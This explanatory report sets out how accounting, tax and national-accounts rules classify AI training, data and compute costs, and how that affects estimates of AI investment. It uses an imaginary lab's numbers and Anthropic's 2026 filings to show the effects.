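# How accounting for AI training, data and compute affects investment figures and forecasts of AI progress

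## What counts as investment in AI, and who keeps the records

Investment is spending that is meant to bring benefits over several years. In artificial intelligence (AI), it covers chips, the data centres that house them, and the work of creating models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model by using computers to adjust billions of internal numbers to fit large amounts of text and other data. Forecasters use the growth of training budgets to judge how fast AI will advance, and some regulators use the size or cost of a training run to decide which developers to watch.

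There is no standard figure for AI investment, partly because there is no standard category for it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compiles comparable statistics on its members, notes in its chapter *Investment* that AI has no agreed definition as a type of investment. Spending on AI is spread across older headings such as computer equipment, software and databases, and research and development (R&D).

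### Making a model and running it

The final training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce a released model, is the cost that gets the most attention, but it is usually a small part of the total. Before it starts, developers run experiments at various scales to see which ideas work, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release. All of this computing, including the final run, is called research compute.

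Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research compute spending that goes to final runs for Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. It was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To price a final run, Denain and Wu divided the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model by the number a chip performs in an hour of real use, then multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. The estimates are rough, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without one family of video models. They also measure spending rather than computation. Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final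 runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computing. Even so, quoting the price of the final run as "the cost of the model" could understate spending on compute alone by a factor of roughly four to ten.

Staff are the other large item. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) covers experiments as well as final training runs. In its sample, R&D staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing the models, computing hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. The staff figures include the shares that companies grant to employees. Without those shares, the staff portion falls to 19–33%, a difference of ten points or more that is separate from the question of whether the spending is an investment. The breakdown has no separate line for data, although developers pay publishers for licences and specialists for written examples.

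Running a finished model for its users is a different sort of cost. Inference compute, the computing used for this, recurs with every question a user asks and leaves nothing behind for next year. Hardly anyone would call it investment. The trouble is that the same kinds of chips do both jobs, and companies have seldom published the split. Epoch AI has pieced it together for three developers:

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
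|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The figures in the two Chinese columns come from published company documents. Those in the Anthropic column come from press reports of the company's own projections, and Epoch AI had to infer some of them. For example, it inferred spending on inference compute from a reported gross margin of 40%. If 40% of revenue was left after the cost of serving customers, that cost was 60% of $4.5bn, or $2.7bn.

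Anthropic's more recent figures, which come from the company itself, are much larger. It recorded $8.945bn of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334bn a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

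Much of this computing happens on other companies' machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers mainly rent from cloud companies. Renting affects the accounts because the cloud company buys the chips and the developer buys time on them.

### Expensing, capitalising and depreciation

Suppose a company buys a server for $300,000 and expects to use it for five years. Accountants capitalise the purchase, which means they record the server as an asset worth $300,000 and charge its cost against profit over several years, here $60,000 a year. This yearly charge for the asset's loss of value is called depreciation. After two years the server is worth $180,000 in the accounts, and after five years it is worth nothing. If the company expensed the server instead, it would record the whole $300,000 as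 a cost in the year of purchase. That year's profit would fall by the full amount, and the server would not appear in the accounts as an asset.

Both methods take the same $300,000 off profit over the five years, and the company pays the cash on the same day, so only the timing of the recorded cost differs. When spending hardly changes from year to year, annual profit soon becomes about the same under either method, because depreciation on past spending roughly matches the new costs being deferred. The difference persists at a company whose spending multiplies every year, because depreciation lags behind new spending.

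Companies call their spending on long-lived physical assets, such as chips and data centres, capital expenditure. A trained model has no physical form but can earn money for a year or more after spending on it stops, so in economic terms it is an intangible asset, like software or the results of research. Detailed accounting rules determine whether a company may record it as one. In practice, companies expense most of their training spending.

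Capitalising also introduces a second quantity, the stock. Spending is an amount per year, while the stock is the accumulated value that remains. It equals last year's stock plus this year's spending minus this year's depreciation. A company that buys one of these $300,000 servers every year has flat spending, but its stock of servers rises from $240,000 at the end of the first year to $600,000 at the end of the fourth, and then stays there. The stock is the figure to use for how much computing the company can do this year, and spending is the figure for how fast it is adding capacity. The stock also depends on an estimate of useful life. If better chips make the servers worthless after three years, a five-year schedule will keep counting them as assets after they have lost their value.

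OpenAI's 2024 figures show the confusion this can cause. Company documents for investors, seen by journalists, put its compute costs at $3bn for training, $1.8bn for inference and $1bn for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". To estimate actual spending, Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, so that the $1bn charge stood for $2bn of spending. Adding the $3bn for training gave $5bn for research compute as a whole. A three-year schedule would make the research cost $3bn and the total $6bn. Nobody outside the company knew which was right. The 9.6% share for OpenAI's final runs also depends on the two-year assumption, and would be about 8% on a three-year schedule.

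### Three records of the same dollar

Financial reports, tax returns and national accounts all record company spending, but they treat it differently, mostly because they are meant for different readers.

A company's managers prepare its financial reports for its owners and lenders, and auditors check them. These readers want to know how the business did and what assets they could rely on, so accountants are wary of assets whose value nobody can verify. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, is meant to help investors decide whether to buy shares in the company's first public offering. The headline numbers in such filings need careful reading. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026 included $72.4bn of expense from revaluing derivatives and other financing instruments, which is unrelated to the cost of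 building AI. EconoTimes reported that the operating loss was $693m on revenue of $16.3bn. Private companies in the US don't have to publish this information, so many figures for AI spending before 2026 come from leaked documents.

Legislators decide what a company may deduct on its tax return and when, and they often set the timing to encourage some activity or raise revenue sooner. A tax return can therefore treat a cost in the opposite way to a financial report. From the 2022 tax year, US law made companies spread the cost of domestic research over five years when calculating taxable income, while the same companies still expensed most research immediately in their reports to shareholders. Congress restored the immediate deduction in 2025. Tax returns are confidential, so analysts rarely work from them directly, but the tax rules affect how much cash a lab has left.

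National accounts are the statistics that yield gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a period. Government statisticians compile them from censuses, surveys, and administrative and business data. To calculate GDP, they subtract the goods and services that producers use up within the period, called intermediate consumption, but not spending on produced assets that will be used for more than a year. That spending is gross fixed capital formation, the official term for investment. It can include assets a company makes for itself, such as in-house software. Statisticians call this own-account production and usually value it at cost. A researcher's salary can therefore count toward the value of a new asset in the national accounts even if the company's own accounts record it as an expense.

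The System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these accounts, has been slow to add intangible assets. The 2008 edition, which countries still follow, recognises software, databases and R&D. The 2025 edition adds data and explicitly classifies AI systems as computer software. The OECD does not expect statistics on the new basis to cover enough countries for comparison before about 2030.

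Official measures with almost the same name can disagree. In Ireland, R&D investment in the national accounts fell from 11.4% of GDP in 2023 to 5.1% in 2024, while another official series, spending on R&D performed in the country, barely moved, from 1.5% to 1.4%. The first series fell because multinational companies moved intellectual property out of Ireland, and the national accounts subtract exports of R&D assets. The second series measures spending on the research itself, so the fall in the first does not mean that research in Ireland halved.

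### An imaginary lab

An example with round numbers makes the effect of these choices easier to follow. An imaginary lab spends $1bn on training in its first year, $3bn in its second and $9bn in its third. Training means everything that goes into making models, including experiments. The third year's $9bn consists of $6bn for rented compute, $2bn for staff and $1bn for bought data. That year the lab takes in $10bn from customers and spends $4bn on serving them.

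The leading AI developers have roughly tripled their compute spending each year. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put OpenAI's growth at about threefold a year and Anthropic's at fourfold. By his figures, Anthropic's spending rose from $433m in 2023 to nearly $10bn in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed to about $50bn of compute spending in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget.

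If the lab expenses its training, the third year looks like this:

| Third year | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 |
| Cost of serving users | −4 |
| Rented compute for training | −6 |
| Staff | −2 |
| Bought data | −1 |
| Result | −3 |

The lab loses $3bn. If its accountants could treat training as an asset, the third year's accounts would include only the first instalment of the $9bn, plus whatever remained to be charged for the much cheaper models of the first two years. Most of the $9bn would move into later years. The loss would shrink, and could become a profit, depending on how long the accountants expected the models to stay useful. Under either treatment, the lab would have the same models and customers and, tax aside, the same $3bn less in the bank.

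Anthropic is close to this position. It had an operating loss of $693m in the first half of 2026 and spent more than $4.4bn on research compute in those six months, so whether it reports an operating profit or a loss depends on how accountants treat that spending.

A forecaster who wants to know whether such a lab can triple its budget again might treat the $3bn loss as a warning, or might focus instead on the $6bn left over after serving customers. A forecaster who only wants the growth rate of training spending gets a factor of three whether the spending is recorded as a cost or as an asset, provided that someone has disclosed it. Similarly, a regulator whose rule refers to the cost of developing a model must decide which costs to include, while one whose rule counts computing operations does not. When does recording a cost rather than an asset change what a forecaster or a regulator concludes?

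## How company accounting rules classify training, data and compute

The imaginary lab cannot choose whichever accounting treatment makes its third year look better. If it is American, it follows generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes these rules and publishes them as numbered topics, cited with the prefix ASC. Companies in most other countries follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Neither board has written a rule for training AI models. According to the accounting firm Crowe, US companies have to apply existing rules that were not designed for AI.

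Five questions are enough to sort most of a lab's costs under US rules:

| Question | What depends on the answer | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company buy the item or make it? | Bought chips and data licences usually start as assets. Home-made data and models usually don't. | ASC 360, 842 and 350-30 |
| Is it for research? | Companies expense research and development as they go. | ASC 730 |
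| Does it have an alternative future use? | A bought item that can serve another purpose can be an asset even if researchers use it. | ASC 730 and 350-30 |
| Is the software for internal use or for sale? | Capitalising starts at a different point for each. | ASC 350-40 and 985-20 |
| Is completion probable? | Until it is, a company expenses the cost of internal-use software. | ASC 350-40 |

### Research

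US companies have expensed their research and development since the 1970s because they can't be sure, when they pay for it, that any benefit will follow. The accounting standard ASC 730, whose definitions are reproduced in FASB's staff paper *Recognition of Intangibles* (2024), defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that might help create or improve a product. Development turns such knowledge into a plan or design, and includes testing alternatives and building prototypes. An AI lab's experiments easily fit these definitions, as do models it trains but never releases.

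A company can avoid immediately expensing an item bought for research if the item has an alternative future use. According to KPMG's 2026 guide *Software data costs*, the company must reasonably expect to use the item in another way and benefit from doing so, and it must be able to do this without developing the item further. An ordinary AI chip meets both conditions because a lab can move it from experiments to serving customers. The lab therefore capitalises the chip and counts its depreciation as research expense while researchers are using it. If a machine were useful for only one experiment, the lab would expense it on the day of purchase.

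### Finished models as software

A finished model is software, and US accounting rules for software depend on how customers get it. ASC 985-20 covers programs that a company sells or licenses for customers to run themselves. ASC 350-40 covers "internal-use" software, which includes products that customers can only reach over the internet as well as systems such as payroll. KPMG puts some popular generative AI applications in this group. A product with a phone app still counts as internal-use if the app does almost nothing without the company's servers.

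For now, ASC 350-40 divides a software project into three stages. Companies capitalise direct costs in the middle stage, when programmers write and test the code, and generally expense costs in the other two. Deloitte's *Accounting for the Development of Generative AI Software Products* (2024) warns that the early stage may last longer for AI projects, because the technology is new and developers can run into problems that threaten the whole project.

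Few programmers still work in neat stages, so FASB abolished them in FASB's *Targeted Improvements to the Accounting for Internal-Use Software* (2025), which accountants know as ASU 2025-06. Companies must apply it to financial years that begin after December 15, 2027, and may adopt it earlier. Under the new rule, capitalising starts when two things are true:

- Managers with the authority to do so have approved the project and committed the money.
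- The company will probably complete the software and use it as intended.

Completion does not count as probable while there is "significant development uncertainty". Such uncertainty exists if the software has novel or unproven features that coding and testing have not yet shown to work. It also exists if the company has not settled the main things the software must do, or is still substantially revising them.

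In one of the Board's examples, a company approves a budget for novel software on February 1 of the first year. It resolves the uncertainty on March 1 of the third year and finishes testing on April 1, when capitalising has to stop. The company therefore expenses 25 months of work and capitalises one. If the project cost the same every month, about 4% of the total would become an asset. The Board foresaw that companies selling novel software over the internet might expense most of the software's cost, and considered that a reasonable outcome.

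Some people who commented on the draft asked the Board how the rules apply to training an AI model, but it declined to say because it had limited the project to a few improvements. The existing text tells companies to expense training costs, but "training" there means teaching employees to use new software. EisnerAmper, another accounting firm, compares training a language model to coding and thinks companies may capitalise the cost once a project qualifies.

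Even then, only direct costs qualify, such as outside services bought for the project and pay for the hours staff spend on it, not general overheads. When a company replaces one program with another, it has to expense any of the old one's cost that it has not yet expensed as soon as the new one is ready. A lab that capitalised its models and replaced each one within a few months would have to do this repeatedly.

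If the lab plans to license copies of its model, say to banks that want to run it on their own machines, ASC 985-20 applies instead. The lab then has to expense all development costs until it reaches technological feasibility, meaning it has done enough design, coding and testing to establish that the product will meet its specifications. Companies usually show this with a working version of the product. An AI model is unlikely to meet its specifications until training is nearly over, so there would be little left to capitalise before release. Deloitte finds that companies tend to capitalise very little under this rule for any kind of software.

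### Data

US GAAP has no specific rule for data either. A FASB task force once discussed what companies should do with the cost of database content and could not agree. Companies therefore fall back on ASC 350-30, the general rule for intangible assets. As KPMG explains, they generally expense data that they generate themselves. They can capitalise a licence to someone else's data, because a contract gives them an identifiable right, and they then depreciate it over the period in which they expect it to be useful. (Accountants call this amortisation when the asset has no physical form.)

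Research is again the exception, so a lab that licenses data for one research project and has no alternative future use for it must expense the whole cost immediately. Suppose a lab pays $600m for three years' use of publishers' archives. If it can train successive models on them, it records an asset and depreciates it by $200m a year. If the contract lets it train only one model, and that model is still at the research stage, it records the full $600m as an expense straight away.

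A lab adds the cost of data useful only for one hosted model to the software asset if it licenses the data after the model's completion has become probable. If the data is useful for several projects, the lab records the licence as a separate asset and may not add its depreciation to the hosted model's cost, because ASC 350-40 treats that depreciation as an indirect cost. ASC 985-20 allows indirect production costs, so a lab that licenses out copies of the same model could add the depreciation. KPMG points out that a long contract with new data arriving each year can produce both expenses and assets, depending on how far along the software was when each batch arrived.

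### Chips, owned and rented

Chips that a company owns fall under ASC 360, the rule for property and equipment, so the company capitalises them. How long the chips actually stay useful has become a major question in adding up AI spending.

A company records rented computing as an expense of the period unless the contract counts as a lease under ASC 842. A contract is a lease if the customer controls identified machines, meaning that the supplier can't in practice swap them for others, and the customer gets substantially all of their output and decides what they do. Ordinary cloud computing isn't a lease, because the provider can run the work on any of its machines. A contract for a particular cluster built for one lab could well be one.

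Suppose the lab has agreed to pay $6bn a year for three years. If the contract is a service, the balance sheet shows only any unpaid bills. If it is a lease, the lab records an asset and a matching debt of about $15.5bn, the present value of the three payments at an 8% interest rate. The yearly expense for an ordinary operating lease is still $6bn, the same as for a service. Measuring investment by the assets on a lab's balance sheet would therefore give very different figures for two contracts for the same chips at the same price.

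Compute can also become part of the cost of a hosted model, but only if the lab can tie it directly to that project. KPMG treats cloud fees as an indirect cost, and so as an expense, if the company does not dedicate the capacity to software development. Under Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development*, a 2026 guide to the cost of AI coding tools, a company that pays by usage may use its records to work out what each project consumed. A fixed minimum payment that the company doesn't expect to use up is more like overhead. In the guide's example, a company pays $1m for the right to process 5bn tokens (the small pieces of text that models work with) but expects to use only 600m. Dividing the $1m among its projects would only spread a fixed cost, so none of it would become an asset on that basis. The same reasoning should apply to a lab that pays for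 a block of computing capacity whether it uses it or not.

### Two accountants and the lab's third year

An accountant needs more detail than the split into compute, staff and data to classify the $9bn that the imaginary lab spent on training in its third year. Suppose that $1.5bn of the compute went on the final training run of a model that customers will use over the internet, and that the staff time spent directly on that run cost $0.2bn. The data consisted of the $0.6bn of licences and $0.4bn of examples that outside specialists wrote for this model before the final run began. The model was ready on the last day of the year, so its depreciation had not started.

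| Expense in the third year, $ billion | Cautious accountant | Bolder accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Compute for the final run | 1.5 | 0 |
| Staff | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Data licences | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Written examples | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| Result for the year | −3.0 | −0.9 |

The two accountants agree about the experiments, which make up half of the budget, but disagree about when completion became probable. The bolder accountant thinks it was when the final run began, because by then the lab had trained several models by the same method, had fixed its targets, and could predict the result from smaller runs. The cautious accountant replies that customers will pay for the new model because it can do things no earlier model could. Nobody will know for certain what those things are until the lab has spent the money and tested the model.

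On compute and staff, the cautious accountant seems closer to what FASB expected for novel software, though the rule allows either approach. KPMG's *Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025) notes that FASB did not specify whether a feature must be new to the company or to the world. KPMG thinks a company may reasonably treat a feature as unproven even if a rival already has it, provided the company has no access to the rival's expertise. Never having built such a feature is not enough. A lab that is catching up could therefore reach a different conclusion from the leader about a very similar model.

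FASB also left "software project" undefined. An accountant could treat either a whole family of models or each individual model as a project, and the choice changes when capitalising can start.

The bolder accountant has a much stronger case on the data licences. Labs routinely reuse text from one model to the next, so a cautious accountant would need a specific reason, such as a restriction in the contract, to expense the whole $0.6bn. But the bolder treatment of compute cannot be justified if the lab rents its chips for a fixed fee and shares them among many projects. The loss would then be $2.4bn rather than $0.9bn.

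### Fine-tuning an existing model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on a smaller set of data, to change how it behaves. If fine-tuning adds functionality to hosted software, meaning the software can now perform tasks it couldn't before, the company applies the same tests as for new software. Otherwise, the work is maintenance and the company expenses it.

Teaching a chatbot to operate a web browser clearly adds a task, and training it on this year's news to keep its answers current is clearly maintenance. But suppose that fine-tuning raises the share of legal questions a model answers correctly from 60% to 85%. One accountant might see no new task, because the model could already answer legal questions. Another could argue that lawyers can now rely on the model for work they couldn't use it for before. Deloitte and KPMG both base the decision on whether training adds new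 abilities or keeps old ones up to date, but neither settles how to classify a large improvement in an existing ability.

Under the broader rule for licensed software, an enhancement can also be a change that extends a product's life or makes it significantly easier to sell. Work that makes a model cheaper to run without giving it new abilities would be an expense for a hosted product, but could count as an enhancement of a licensed one.

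These rules can favour small projects over large ones. In another of FASB's examples, a company hires an experienced supplier to install and adapt an established business system. The company starts capitalising costs on the day it signs the contract, because the system is already proven. A hospital group that pays a contractor to adapt an existing model to its paperwork could make a similar argument and record an asset of a few million dollars, while the lab that spent billions creating the model might record none.

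### The six tests of IAS 38

Outside the US, most companies use IAS 38, the IASB's standard on intangible assets. It separates research from development, which ASC 730 does not. Companies always expense research. They must capitalise development from the moment they can demonstrate all of the following:

1. It is technically feasible to complete the asset.
2. The company intends to complete it and to use or sell it.
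3. The company is able to use or sell it.
4. The asset will probably generate economic benefits, for example because a market for it exists.
5. The company has the technical, financial and other resources to finish it.
6. The company can reliably measure what it spends on the development.

A lab that can't separate the research phase of a project from the development phase has to treat all of it as research. That would apply to most of the imaginary lab's $4.5bn of experimental compute. For the $1.5bn final run, the lab can easily show intention and ability, and it can easily show a market if customers already pay for the previous model. It might struggle with the resources test if it needs another round of funding to finish the run. To meet the measurement test, it needs records that tie chips and staff time to the run. Technical feasibility is harder to show, and the two accountants would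 have much the same argument about it.

IAS 38 does not distinguish between hosted and licensed models. It also lets companies capitalise data more readily. A company that buys a data licence separately can presume that the licence will bring benefits, so it records the $0.6bn as an asset. It may also add depreciation on the licence to the cost of a model that qualifies. IAS 38 sets a strong presumption against capitalising fine-tuning, because most later spending only maintains the benefits that an existing asset already provides.

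A company must capitalise costs when it meets the six tests, but its managers decide when it has met them. Once they have expensed a cost, they can't capitalise it later, even if the model succeeds.

### When one company buys another's model

The rules change when a company acquires a model through a takeover. Suppose a large company buys a small lab for $2bn, and valuers attribute $800m of the price to a half-trained model. Under US rules, the buyer records the model as an $800m asset, whether or not it has an alternative future use, and keeps it on the balance sheet until it completes or abandons the project. If the buyer's own researchers have a half-trained model of the same quality, the buyer will normally have expensed everything it spent on that model, so the model does not appear on the balance sheet.

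Under FASB's rules, if the buyer had acquired only the half-trained model, and not a business, it would have had to expense the $800m immediately, unless the model had an alternative future use. After a takeover, the buyer must also expense whatever it spends on research to finish the model, so the balance sheet would include what it paid for the half-trained model but not the cost of finishing it.

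Accountants can also disagree about whether a purchase counts as a business. Under US rules, it does not if substantially all of the value lies in a single asset, such as one model. The classification of a small lab could therefore depend on how much of the price valuers assign to its model.

The treatment differs because in a purchase two independent parties have agreed on a price, which is better evidence of value than a lab's record of its own costs. But the price covers the whole company, so the $800m is still an estimate. Because of this difference, a company that buys its models will seem to own far more intangible assets than one that makes them, even if the models are equally good.

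### The same research on a US tax return

Tax law, not these accounting rules, determines what a lab can deduct from its taxable income. The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 rewrote section 174 of the US tax code so that, starting in 2022, companies had to spread their research costs, explicitly including software development, over five years for domestic research and fifteen for research abroad. The five years began in the middle of the year in which a company spent the money, so it could deduct only 10% of its domestic research costs in the first year.

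This could produce a tax bill for a company that was losing money. Suppose the imaginary lab's three years fall in this period, all its training spending counts as domestic research, and it has no earlier losses to use. In the third year it can deduct $0.2bn of the first year's $1bn, $0.6bn of the second year's $3bn and $0.9bn of the third year's $9bn, a total of $1.7bn. It has $6bn left after serving customers, so its taxable income is $4.3bn. At the federal rate of 21%, it owes about $0.9bn in a year when it reports a $3bn loss to shareholders.

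Section 174A, enacted in July 2025, restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in tax years that begin after 2024. The lab could now deduct the whole $9bn, so it would owe no tax and would have a $3bn tax loss to use against later profits. Companies still have to deduct the cost of research abroad over fifteen years. They may deduct what remained of their 2022–2024 domestic research costs either all in 2025 or over 2025 and 2026.

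The lab reports a research expense of $9bn under both tax rules, because ASC 730 does not depend on the tax code. The choice of tax rule can change the income tax it reports, and does change its cash flow. An improvement in a US lab's cash flow in 2025 could therefore come from the change in the law rather than from more profitable models.

### Why the boards move slowly

FASB considered a single rule under which companies would capitalise all software costs once completion was probable, whether the software was hosted or licensed. FASB records that investors generally disliked the idea. They want to compare profits across companies, which is harder if some capitalise and others don't. Some investors see the cost of developing software for customers as a normal annual running expense. Companies that make software worried about the expense of tracking the costs, and about having to write off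 assets they had recorded too early.

Some investors were also uneasy about how much would depend on managers' judgement. In the imaginary lab, a manager could improve the year's result by $1.7bn by deciding that completion became probable on the day the final run began rather than the day it ended. Expensing everything removes that choice, but it can leave most of a technology company's value off its balance sheet. It also makes companies that grow by takeover look different in their accounts from those that build their own products. IASB staff found mixed views on whether to do anything about either problem.

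There is little pressure for radical change in the US. FASB received 43 letters on its 2024 staff paper. Its *Accounting for and Disclosure of Intangibles* (2025), a set of slides for a joint meeting with the IASB, reports minimal support for a project on recognising internally developed intangibles as assets. There was some support for more disclosure, and investors in particular wanted a more detailed breakdown of companies' research spending. Board members had already said that any project should address specific kinds of intangible asset rather than rewrite the rules broadly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Assets Driving AI Economy Vie for US Accounting Board Refresh* (2025).

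Accounts differ on what the Board did when it returned to the subject on May 13, 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reported that it voted against taking on a project to modernise the research rules. Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* (2026) reported that it gave its staff suggestions for further research and made no decisions on intangibles. On either account, FASB is not drafting a new rule for research costs. The Board is following the physical side of the AI boom through a research project on current trends, begun in April, that includes investment in data infrastructure, according to Deloitte's *FASB Adds New Research Project to Its Agenda* (2026).

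The IASB has gone slightly further. It is reviewing the whole of IAS 38, and on November 19, 2026, twelve of its thirteen members agreed on the next steps. IASB staff will examine whether parts of the recognition rules, which include the six tests, are failing to work as intended. They will also work on better disclosure in four areas that users of accounts identified, and they are trying out possible changes on test cases, including cloud computing. The next milestone is a decision on the project's direction, so companies will close their 2026 accounts, and probably those of several years to come, under the existing tests.

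## Reading AI spending out of a lab's accounts

Under the current rules, most of a lab's training spending ends up among its expenses. Anyone who wants to know how much the lab invested has to pick the investment out of its costs, which takes four steps:

1. Find what the company spent on computing in the period.
2. Split that figure into research compute and inference compute.
3. Take financing charges out of the reported loss, and decide what to do about staff pay in shares.
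4. Look for computing that the company has promised to buy but has not yet recorded as an expense.

Anthropic is the best company to try this on. Its October filing gave figures up to June 2026, and an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. These interim figures are unaudited (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Anthropic set the price range for its shares in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the sale raised $81.3bn (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

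### Finding the compute spending

Companies can sort their costs by purpose, such as research or marketing, or by what they bought, such as computing or labour. Anthropic's "compute and infrastructure expense" groups costs by what the company bought, so it includes computing for both research and customers.

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives the fullest set of filed figures in its profile *Anthropic*. It reports compute expense of $18.808bn for the first nine months of 2026, against $4.381bn in the same period of 2025. Most quarterly figures can be calculated from these filed figures by subtraction, and the rest from the ratios of revenue to compute in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) and Parekh's *AI* (2026).

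| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Compute expense, $ billion | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | about 3.0 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 |

So far this expense has captured nearly all of Anthropic's computing, because the company rents almost everything. Its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482m. Anthropic appears to expense its training costs rather than record them as an asset, since most of its computing goes to R&D, which US companies generally have to expense, and $482m leaves little room for capitalized training.

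The expense may soon become a worse guide to spending. Tully describes a new "hybrid" approach in which Anthropic buys some of the chips itself and pays to equip data centres that other companies operate. Suppose it buys $10bn of chips on January 1 and depreciates them over five years. That year's expense includes $2bn of depreciation, so a reader who looks only at the expense misses the other $8bn. Adding capital expenditure on computing to the expense and subtracting the depreciation on it corrects this. The adjustment was trivial in 2025 but may not be in 2027.

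Compute expense also mixes price with quantity. Anthropic's rose by 78% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but $5.0bn of the third-quarter total was for computing under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50%, and the second quarter had no such contracts, the same computing at long-term prices would have cost about $8.2bn, a rise of 48%. A forecaster who reads the full 78% as growth in computing would overestimate how fast Anthropic's experiments and training runs could grow.

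### Separating research from inference

Inference for paying customers belongs under cost of revenue, the heading for what a company spends to deliver what it has sold. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's cost of revenue at $2.4bn for the first half of 2026. With revenue of $16.286bn, that gives a gross margin of about 85%, the same figure as in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

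So it is possible to calculate a gross margin, but only from cost of revenue. Subtracting the whole compute expense from revenue would give 45%, which is not the gross margin because most of that computing was not for serving customers. Sacra gives the same warning about the ratio of revenue to compute. The margin was far lower a year earlier, at about 12%. Kahn reports that cost of revenue rose by 135%, which implies that it was about $1.0bn in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.163bn.

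If the whole $2.4bn cost of revenue went on computing, inference made up 27% of compute expense, which fits the earlier report that less than a third went to serving customers. Some of the remaining $6.5bn may be neither research nor paid inference. For example, a lab might count the cost of answering free chatbot users as marketing. Since most of the compute expense went to R&D, research compute must have been at least $4.5bn, and $6.5bn is a reasonable guess at the upper end. The upper end could be slightly higher if cost of revenue includes other things, such as payment fees.

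Kahn also reports that Anthropic spent $9.7bn on "computing and infrastructure costs" for research and development in the same six months. This can't be right as a figure for computing, because it exceeds the $8.945bn that the company spent on computing for all purposes. The likeliest explanation is that $9.7bn was the entire R&D expense, including salaries. On that reading, Anthropic's total costs of about $17.0bn divide in two ways:

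| By purpose | $ billion | By what it bought | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 2.4 | Computing and infrastructure | 8.9 |
| Research and development | 9.7 | Staff and everything else | 8.0 |
| Marketing, administration and other | 4.9 | | |
| Total | 17.0 | Total | 17.0 |

R&D would then have consisted of roughly $6.5bn of computing and $3.2bn of staff and other costs.

### From the net loss back to the business

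Almost all of the gap between Anthropic's $80.7bn net loss and its $0.7bn operating loss in the first half of 2026 comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1bn through a note that converts at a fixed price, and its shares then rise to two and a half times that price. The lender could now claim shares worth $2.5bn. If the company reports the note at its current value, it records the extra $1.5bn as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash.

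Anthropic's valuation rose by almost exactly that much, from $380bn in February 2026 to $965bn in May. This produced the $72.4bn revaluation charge and another $8.8bn that Parekh traces to agreements to sell more notes. With the operating loss, these come to $81.9bn, so other income of about $1.1bn, probably mostly interest on the company's cash, must have offset part of the total. In the third quarter, revaluation accounted for $21.9bn of a $23.3bn net loss.

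The lender records the opposite entry. Amazon has invested $8bn in Anthropic through such notes, and in one quarter it raised the value of its private holdings by $12.3bn, mainly because of Anthropic, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* shows from Amazon's report. None of these amounts shows how much either company spent on AI.

Pay in shares is a harder case. Anthropic publishes an adjusted operating result that leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions:

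| $ billion | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net result | −80.7 | −23.3 |
| Operating result | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating result | 1.6 | about 2.5 |

The excluded items for the third quarter come to about $3.1bn. Of this, $2.0bn was for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), which leaves about $1.1bn for share-based pay.

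Anyone working out how long Anthropic's money will last should exclude the donations and the researchers' shares, since neither uses cash. An estimate of investment should exclude the donations but include the researchers' shares, because researchers accept shares in place of salary, and a lab whose shares nobody wanted would have to pay them more in cash. US filings usually break share-based pay down by department, and the R&D portion is the one to count.

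### An earlier estimate and the filed figures

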